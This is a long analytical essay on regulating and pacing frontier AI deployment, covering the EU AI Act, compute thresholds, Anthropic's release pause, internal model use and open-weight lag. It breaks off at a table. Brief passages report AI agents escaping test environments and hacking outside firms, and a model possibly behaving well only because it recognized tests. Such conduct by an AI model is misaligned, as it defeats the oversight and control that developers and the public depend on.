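The European Union's AI Act sets rules for many fields in one law. It classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, border control and safety components of products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible. The law permits these uses but raises R for all of them.

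These duties were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
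|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for more time. Unlike the American nuclear rules, Europe's AI rules were loosened before they applied. At that point, regulators had no enforcement record to defend, and companies could point to future costs.

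The postponed duties remain law and could still become a lasting cost. But the delay is evidence against assuming that a law will restrain AI from its original start date. For 16 months, companies can sell hiring software without meeting the new requirements, though older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. By the time the duties begin, employers may depend on the software, which would make strict enforcement harder.

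### How general chatbots get around these limits

Most of these rules apply to products sold for a particular purpose or to people who offer a particular service, but general chatbots have no single purpose. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by its intended use, which the agency judges mainly from the maker's claims. A company therefore needs clearance to sell a model for finding tumors, but usually not to sell a general chatbot if it makes no medical claims. The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act also depend largely on a system's intended purpose, though the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.

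People can ask a chatbot for a service that the law restricts. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Illinois bans companies from selling AI therapy, but someone in Chicago can still describe a panic attack to a general chatbot and ask what to do. A chatbot can replace more of a service when that service is mainly information.

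| Restricted service | What a general chatbot can provide | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | Nothing useful | The ride |
| Flying an airliner | Nothing useful | The second pilot |
| Reading a scan | An opinion on an uploaded image | A report that a surgeon or insurer will accept |
| Legal advice | Advice and draft documents | Representation in court |
| Therapy | A similar conversation | A diagnosis that an insurer will accept, or emergency care |

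Limits on AI in driving and flying are more effective because the restricted act is physical and involves a vehicle that regulators can identify. In medicine and law, the strongest remaining controls are on official acts, such as prescribing a drug or filing a case for a client. A patient who consults a chatbot may still need a doctor for a prescription, but may never see one if the chatbot convinces them that nothing is wrong.

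Field-by-field rules can also push people toward less specialized products. Woebot's makers wrote its responses in advance and tested it in clinical trials, but it closed partly because of the cost of approval. ChatGPT faced no such cost, and its users could keep discussing their mental health with it. In this case, a high R for the specialized product gave an advantage to a general product that no regulator had approved for therapy, rather than keeping AI out of therapy.

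Developers have set some limits themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services for tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. OpenAI said the rule was not new and that ChatGPT would keep helping people understand legal and health information, but a rule for users has little effect if the model still answers their questions.

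Liability can apply to general chatbots that licensing doesn't cover. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Lawsuits like this raise pL for the developer whatever purpose it claims for the product. The developer may respond by making its chatbot more cautious about a subject, but it has little reason to withhold a stronger model that earns money from thousands of other uses.

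## Limits on releasing general-purpose models

Laws written for particular products miss much of what people do with general chatbots, so some governments now regulate the model itself. The EU, California and New York have such laws, but only the EU's lets a regulator take a model off the market. The regulator had not used that power by early December 2026. The clearest limit in force at that time was Anthropic's own decision to stop releasing new frontier models to the public.

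### What the laws can stop

A *compute threshold* is the number of training operations above which a legal rule applies to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as a "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The main duties in both state laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

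| Law | Trigger | Can it stop a release? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | Yes | Requests for information, but no announced fine or restriction |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No | Disclosure duties in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

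SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and officials check what they disclose. A developer that files accurate reports does not need permission to release a model.

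Legislators in California and New York voted for stronger limits than their states enacted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have prohibited releasing a large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it out of the final law.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern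 mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under the AI Act, the Commission would request such a step from the developer and could fine it for refusing.

Developers don't need approval to release a model in Europe, though they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Waymo, by contrast, can't carry a passenger in California until regulators issue a permit. In Europe, the Commission has to find any problem itself, and its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

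So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Formal investigations could open in December (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts much research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them.

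Fines alone are unlikely to stop a release. Suppose a stronger model would raise a company's worldwide sales from €10 billion to €11 billion. The largest possible fine would be €330 million, a third of one year's extra sales, and the company might never have to pay it. A lasting limit must grow with V, the value of deployment. The fine does, but it remains much smaller than V. Losing European customers would cost the company more, so the power to restrict a model, rather than the fine, could change its decision. The company could still sell the model elsewhere.

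Italy's use of privacy law in 2023 shows how such a restriction might work. At the end of March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. This was a short *moving lag*, and it ended without OpenAI making its model less capable.

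### Compute thresholds as proxy rules

A compute threshold is a *proxy rule*, like the FAA's speed limit, and has similar advantages. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a regulator doesn't have to decide which capabilities are dangerous. The rule also doesn't affect universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs above the threshold.

The relationship between speed and sonic booms depends on physics, but the relationship between computation and capability changes every year. At the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, developers need only a sixth as much computation each year to train a model to a given level. If a law starts with a threshold of T, the threshold that would cover the same capability t years later is

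T ÷ 6^t

| Years after the law passes | Threshold needed to cover the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a paper by Anthropic's chief science officer published on December 4, 2026, provided evidence that models were falling below the American thresholds (Kaplan, 2026). It reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer, and that some of the models below that number had advanced the frontier. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

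The disclosure leaves some doubt about the strongest models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. If even one of Anthropic's models did, the company remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish its risk plan. But it does not have to publish a report for each new model below the threshold, even if the new model is better than an older one above it.

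Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10^25 training operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's paper. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a threshold ten times lower would make up for only about 15 months of progress. It would also cover more old models that nobody considers dangerous any longer. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2022, and much smaller models now outperform it.

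Newsom had given a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, which also used 10^26. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same number. The EU's rule is more flexible, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

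A compute threshold becomes too loose as developers learn to get more capability from less compute, whereas the FAA's speed limit became too strict as aircraft improved. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses when it runs.

These errors do limited harm while the law only requires disclosure. They would matter much more if a government banned the release of models above a threshold, since developers would have a strong reason to train just below it.

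### Limits based on measured capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects a broad range of ability in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the next stage of training.

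Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four older OpenAI models, with capability measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
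| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the measure. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could adjust its training to make this loss look worse without harming the finished product. But to lower its score on a broad set of tests, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

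The third problem is that a cap on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments in that stage, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to misbehave. As evidence, he compares four recent Claude models that went through this stage together. Their scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which had the strongest pretraining. But the largest model was also the best at recognizing tests, which may be the only reason it behaved well. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

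He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding the capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This would bring regulators much closer to limiting what they care about, but they would need reliable tests, which are getting harder to produce. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the testing organization METR, found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had already warned that capability tests were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected of them.

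A third option is to cap the total computation a company uses to improve AI, including experiments and training runs. This cap would be harder to avoid by training efficiently, because researchers also need computation to find more efficient methods. However, it is hard to decide which work counts as improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They would exempt safety research and computation used to serve customers. A cap designed this way would slow progress at the frontier without restricting releases, so it would probably narrow the *deployment gap*.

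### GPT-2 and face recognition

Companies have sometimes withheld a capability without any law requiring it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

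In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of OpenAI's full model that they had trained themselves with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's restriction therefore kept the capability from the public for only six months. By 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a similar model for $672.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the parameters private and sold access, so it could earn money from the model and still cut off customers who misused it.

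Face recognition stayed off the market for longer. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built a tool that could identify people from a photograph and decided not to release it. Facebook's engineers also built one. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that one of them demonstrated it in 2017 with a phone strapped to the brim of a hat. The phone spoke the name of a person he looked at. Both companies used the technology to sort photos or suggest tags for friends, but neither let users identify strangers.

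Clearview AI, a small start-up, collected about three billion photos from Facebook and other websites and sold the police a tool for searching them by face. In the year before Hill revealed this in January 2020, more than 600 law enforcement agencies started using the tool. Another company, PimEyes, lets the public search for faces.

The condition for deployment explains why Clearview went ahead when Google and Facebook did not. Google and Facebook earned billions of dollars from advertising and could lose users and face new regulation if the tool caused a scandal, so pL was large compared with V. Clearview had no other business to protect, so the same tool was worth the risk. Published research also made face recognition easier to build every year, until a company with little to lose could build it.

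In a 2022 settlement under an Illinois privacy law, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States. Police forces outside Illinois could remain customers. By withholding the technology, the large companies had delayed it by roughly six to nine years, depending on whether the delay ended when Clearview started in 2017 or when the public learned of the company.

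### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The company set a condition for ending the pause but no date, and it had not announced an end by December 5.

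Existing models, including Fable 5.2, remained on sale. According to Kaplan's data, Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 on its capability index in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's best public model had improved by 9.5 points between June and November, so the 6.9-point gap equals three or four months of progress at that rate.

Investors did not seem to object to the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. The price may have risen for other reasons, and a short pause costs little. It is harder to say how investors would react if a rival released a clearly better model while Anthropic was still waiting.

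The release pause is separate from the training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, although some news reports combined the two. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the training delay does not affect the availability of current models and that more than 100 technical employees are moving to safety-related work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

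The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that this estimate assumes Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. The training run should therefore start from a better design. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. If capability doubled every year, a postponement of two to three days would leave it about 0.5% lower on a given date, compared with 8% lower for a full six weeks.

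The project expects rules that delay the use of new models in AI research to have more effect. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table gives the project's median estimates.

| Waiting period | Assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Applies throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
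| 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland calls the second assumption generous and the uncertainty high. The estimates also depend on the project's view that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. A company could still sell a new model to the public during the waiting period.

### Amodei's proposed law

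Amodei's position on regulation became much stricter during 2026. Early in the year he argued that governments should start with transparency laws such as SB 53. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called that inadequate for someone warning of a catastrophe. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted frontier models to undergo testing as aircraft do, with the government able to block or reverse a release that failed. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a federal law:

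1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test every frontier model.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
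5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not improved to match.

Unlike the state laws, this one could stop a release, because a company could not lawfully sell a model that failed a required test. It would raise R in the condition for deployment from the cost of paperwork to the cost of passing the test. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they comply, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That would keep pL in place alongside R.

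Under the fifth element of Amodei's proposal, a company could release a blocked model once its safeguards caught up, so it sets no fixed limit. If companies kept improving their safeguards, released models would lag behind the frontier but keep advancing. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The government would also have to judge when safeguards were good enough. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies even less. He would prefer a cap on the computation used for AI research. Amodei is open to such a cap but favors blocking individual models, since companies could then get approval sooner by making their models safer.

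Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The concern has a reasonable basis. If testing and reporting cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%.

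Sacks had made a similar complaint in August, when he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". In response, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending, or apply only to the most capable models.

Such exemptions protect small companies but would do less for a mid-sized rival about to reach the frontier. By then, Anthropic might already have experience with the tests and be selling approved models. But the waiting period would set back the leading company most, because it has the strongest models to use in its research. Whether the law would help Anthropic overall depends on details that Amodei has not settled.

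Critics can also point to a promise that Anthropic abandoned in February 2026. The company had committed in 2023 to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic reasoned that the world gains little when it withholds its own dangerous models if other companies release theirs anyway. Kaplan added that staying at the frontier lets Anthropic study the strongest models and gives it more influence when it calls for regulation. The company said it would still keep its original commitments if it had a substantial lead over its rivals.

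The current release pause is unlikely to last long, for the same reason. American frontier companies are only months apart, so a rival could soon offer what Anthropic is withholding. Johnson reports that Amodei does not intend to hold back alone while competitors overtake Anthropic, and hopes the pause will lead them to support a wider slowdown. The abandoned promise strengthens his case for legislation, because a law could bind Anthropic's American rivals too and would be harder for Anthropic to drop.

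## Where limits on deployment leak

A limit on selling an AI model can leave its capability in use elsewhere. The developer can keep using the model, somebody can publish a copy, a rival can sell an equivalent, and armed forces are often exempt from civilian rules. Of these four gaps, the American ban on supersonic flight over land had only the military exemption, and it has lasted 53 years.

### Developers' use of their own models

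In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median had been a little over $600 in mid-August, as OpenAI reported at the time. That growth fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

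OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them without any human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that the figures do not measure gains in capability alone, because researchers may also have learned which tasks suit agents. Staff also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents.

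A developer can therefore profit from a model it never sells. Suppose an unreleased model costs $1 billion to build and lets the company finish its next product three months early. If that product earns $20 billion a year, the extra three months bring in $5 billion. Boeing could not have profited this way from a supersonic airliner it could not sell, because the airliner would not have helped its engineers design the next aircraft much sooner.

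The best outside evidence on internal use comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

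The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also provides little evidence about research without clear right answers. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Charnock and colleagues point out that there is no standard procedure for reporting on models used internally. OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers publish measures of how much AI speeds up their research, but nothing requires them to use the same measures.

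The public also gets each model late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that a company's most capable systems typically spend weeks or months in internal use before release. OpenAI's spending on agents rose steeply in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that competition may lead companies to release less, to keep rivals from using their best systems. That would widen the *deployment gap* for the public without any new law.

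The law does cover some internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to EconoTimes, the state sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards. A successful suit would raise pL, the expected penalty, for models that no customer has used, but the developer could still use them internally with better safeguards.

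A restriction on one model can also push work onto others. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that teams moved other models onto enough chips to offset about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed. The restriction still did what OpenAI wanted for Astra, and the other models were presumably less dangerous, but it did much less to slow the company's research as a whole.

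A proposal on Willison's blog would reverse the usual limit by having the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could have access to it. This would remove the leader's private advantage, but it would not stop the frontier from advancing. A rival could use the leader's model to build a better one, and only then would the restriction pass to the rival.

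### Whether blocking release slows development

Blocked construction slowed nuclear power because builders learned mainly by building, and suppliers left when the orders stopped. An AI developer can train, test and use a model without selling it, so it still gains most of the experience when deployment is limited, though it could lose revenue, data from users and funding.

Revenue matters most, because it pays for chips. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue in August at more than $65 billion. A company that withholds only its newest model can still sell its older ones, but its customers may leave for a rival's better model. If it lost 5% of its remaining revenue each month it trailed a rival, its revenue would be down 14% after three months and 46% after a year. Under an industry-wide limit, each company would lose fewer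 customers, because they would have no better model to switch to, but it would still miss out on the new business that a stronger model would have brought in.

User data is harder to value. Conversations show a developer where its model fails and what people want from it, and in 2025 Anthropic began training on the chats of consumers who allowed it. But staff who run agents all day produce similar evidence, at least about programming and research. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. Employees' use of a model reveals less about how it handles a frightened patient or a teenager's homework.

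A company can get some feedback on a model without releasing it. In October OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and revised 14 others. Mathematicians outside the company could read and criticize the results, though they couldn't run the model. Limiting a model's release doesn't keep its capabilities from affecting the public if its output can still be published.

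Investors do not always insist on a product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Its investors were presumably expecting something valuable later, so a permanent ban on selling stronger models would damage this kind of funding much more than a delay would. The $3 billion is also small compared with what the largest developers now borrow for data centers.

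Blocking release could even speed up research for a while, because chips that would have served customers become available for experiments. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that companies quickly find other work for idle chips. A delay of some months, like Anthropic's current pause, would probably slow development very little. A block that lasted for years and covered every company would slow it more by reducing revenue and the supply of chips. These predictions are inferred from companies that still sell other models or hope to sell one soon, since no leading developer has faced a long ban on releases.

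### Copies that nobody can recall

An *open-weight model* has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

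| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and related skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
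| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its model look stronger than it is. Even the longest estimate of the lag is under a year, so a capability on general release in a closed model will probably appear in a downloadable one fairly soon.

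A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own servers and can switch it off or block a customer. With an open-weight model, users have their own copies of the file. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the developer deletes the original, other people can upload their copies, and the developer can't disable the model on machines it doesn't control. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. By contrast, a handful of officials were able to ground every Concorde in 2000 because there were only about a dozen planes, at known airports.

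People can improve a model's weights after downloading them. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 468* on PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI systems can raise the performance of an open-weight model. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026. With more computing power, the winning system produced versions of one small model that together beat the developer's official version. A downloaded model could therefore become more capable than it was when a regulator last assessed it.

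A model several months behind the frontier can still do serious harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Any limit that one developer sets for itself holds for less time because others can copy its models. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November was three or four months of progress ahead of its best public one. If open-weight models are four months behind public closed models, an open-weight model should match the unreleased one in seven or eight months. Using the lag measured on private tests, it would take 11 to 14 months. Copying GPT-2 took only six months, but GPT-2 was far cheaper to train.

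The lag could grow if companies stopped releasing their best models. Developers of open-weight models learn partly from closed ones, for example through distillation, in which they train a new model on an existing model's answers. They can't do this with a model they can't query. The supply of open weights also depends on a few companies choosing to publish them. Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba have released strong open-weight models, but Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the companies' servers. The historical cases provide little evidence about how long companies will keep publishing weights, because nuclear designers and aircraft makers never gave away a finished product.

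### Releasing before a rival does

More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to deliberately slow AI development. The letter, which Clark reprinted, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

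A simple game shows why people can sincerely want to limit deployment and still not do it. Two companies, A and B, each have a model that might be dangerous and must decide whether to hold it back or release it. The numbers are what each would gain in a year, minus its share of any harm.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 13 |
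| **A releases** | A gets 13, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Both companies would rather hold back together and get 10 each than both release and get 6 each. But A gets 3 more by releasing whatever B does (13 rather than 10 if B holds back, and 6 rather than 3 if B releases). The same is true for B, so both release and get 6.

Both companies hold back if the expected penalty for releasing is more than 3. If the fine is 5 and regulators catch half of all violations, the expected penalty is 2.5 and both companies still release. If better verification lets regulators catch 80%, the same fine produces an expected penalty of 4. Releasing alone is then worth 9, which is less than the 10 from holding back, and joining a race is worth 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back while the other company releases.

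If the law covers only A, however, A holds back and B releases. A gets 3 instead of the 6 it would have had with no law, and the public is exposed to the model anyway. A national law has this problem when rivals abroad can sell the same capability. For the same reason, a company might support a law that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone. Italy's imports of French nuclear power were a mild version of the problem.

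Companies can sometimes restrain each other without a penalty, if each would respond to the other's release. Suppose A releases first and B follows after m months. Over a year A gets

(13m + 6(12 − m)) ÷ 12

which is more than 10 only if B takes at least seven months. If B followed after three months, a realistic gap between American frontier companies, A would get 7.75 and would have done better to wait. But this works only if B really would have held back otherwise, and if A's lead ends when B catches up. A company that used its three months of extra revenue and customers to build a better successor might stay ahead for much longer, and the temptation to go first would return.

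The result also depends on the payoffs assumed. A company or country that is behind may see joint restraint as preserving the leader's position, in which case it would prefer a race. Adding players makes agreement harder still, since one defector is enough to break it.

Regulators can see a general release the day it happens, whereas secret internal use or training may leave no public trace. An agreement not to release would therefore be the easiest kind to verify, but it would leave participants free to compete through internal use and training, where they may expect the largest gains.

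### What governments have agreed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, effective November 19, to stop them from using remote access to get around the controls (BIS, 2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's license requirements. A company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about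 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that already served such customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

Like a *compute threshold* for training, the limit is a *proxy rule*. It is based on the number of chips at a single data center or across linked ones, so a customer might try to spread its work over several unconnected sites. It also does not affect models that Chinese developers have already trained and published. In the same document, the bureau removed a 2025 control on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The government had already said it would not enforce that control.

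The rule could still greatly affect open-weight models, because Chinese companies make most of the best ones. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad. That would lengthen the lag between closed and open models, but it would still be a *moving lag* rather than a *fixed limit*.

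The international agreements of the same month bind nobody to hold back a model.

| Measure | Who took part | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
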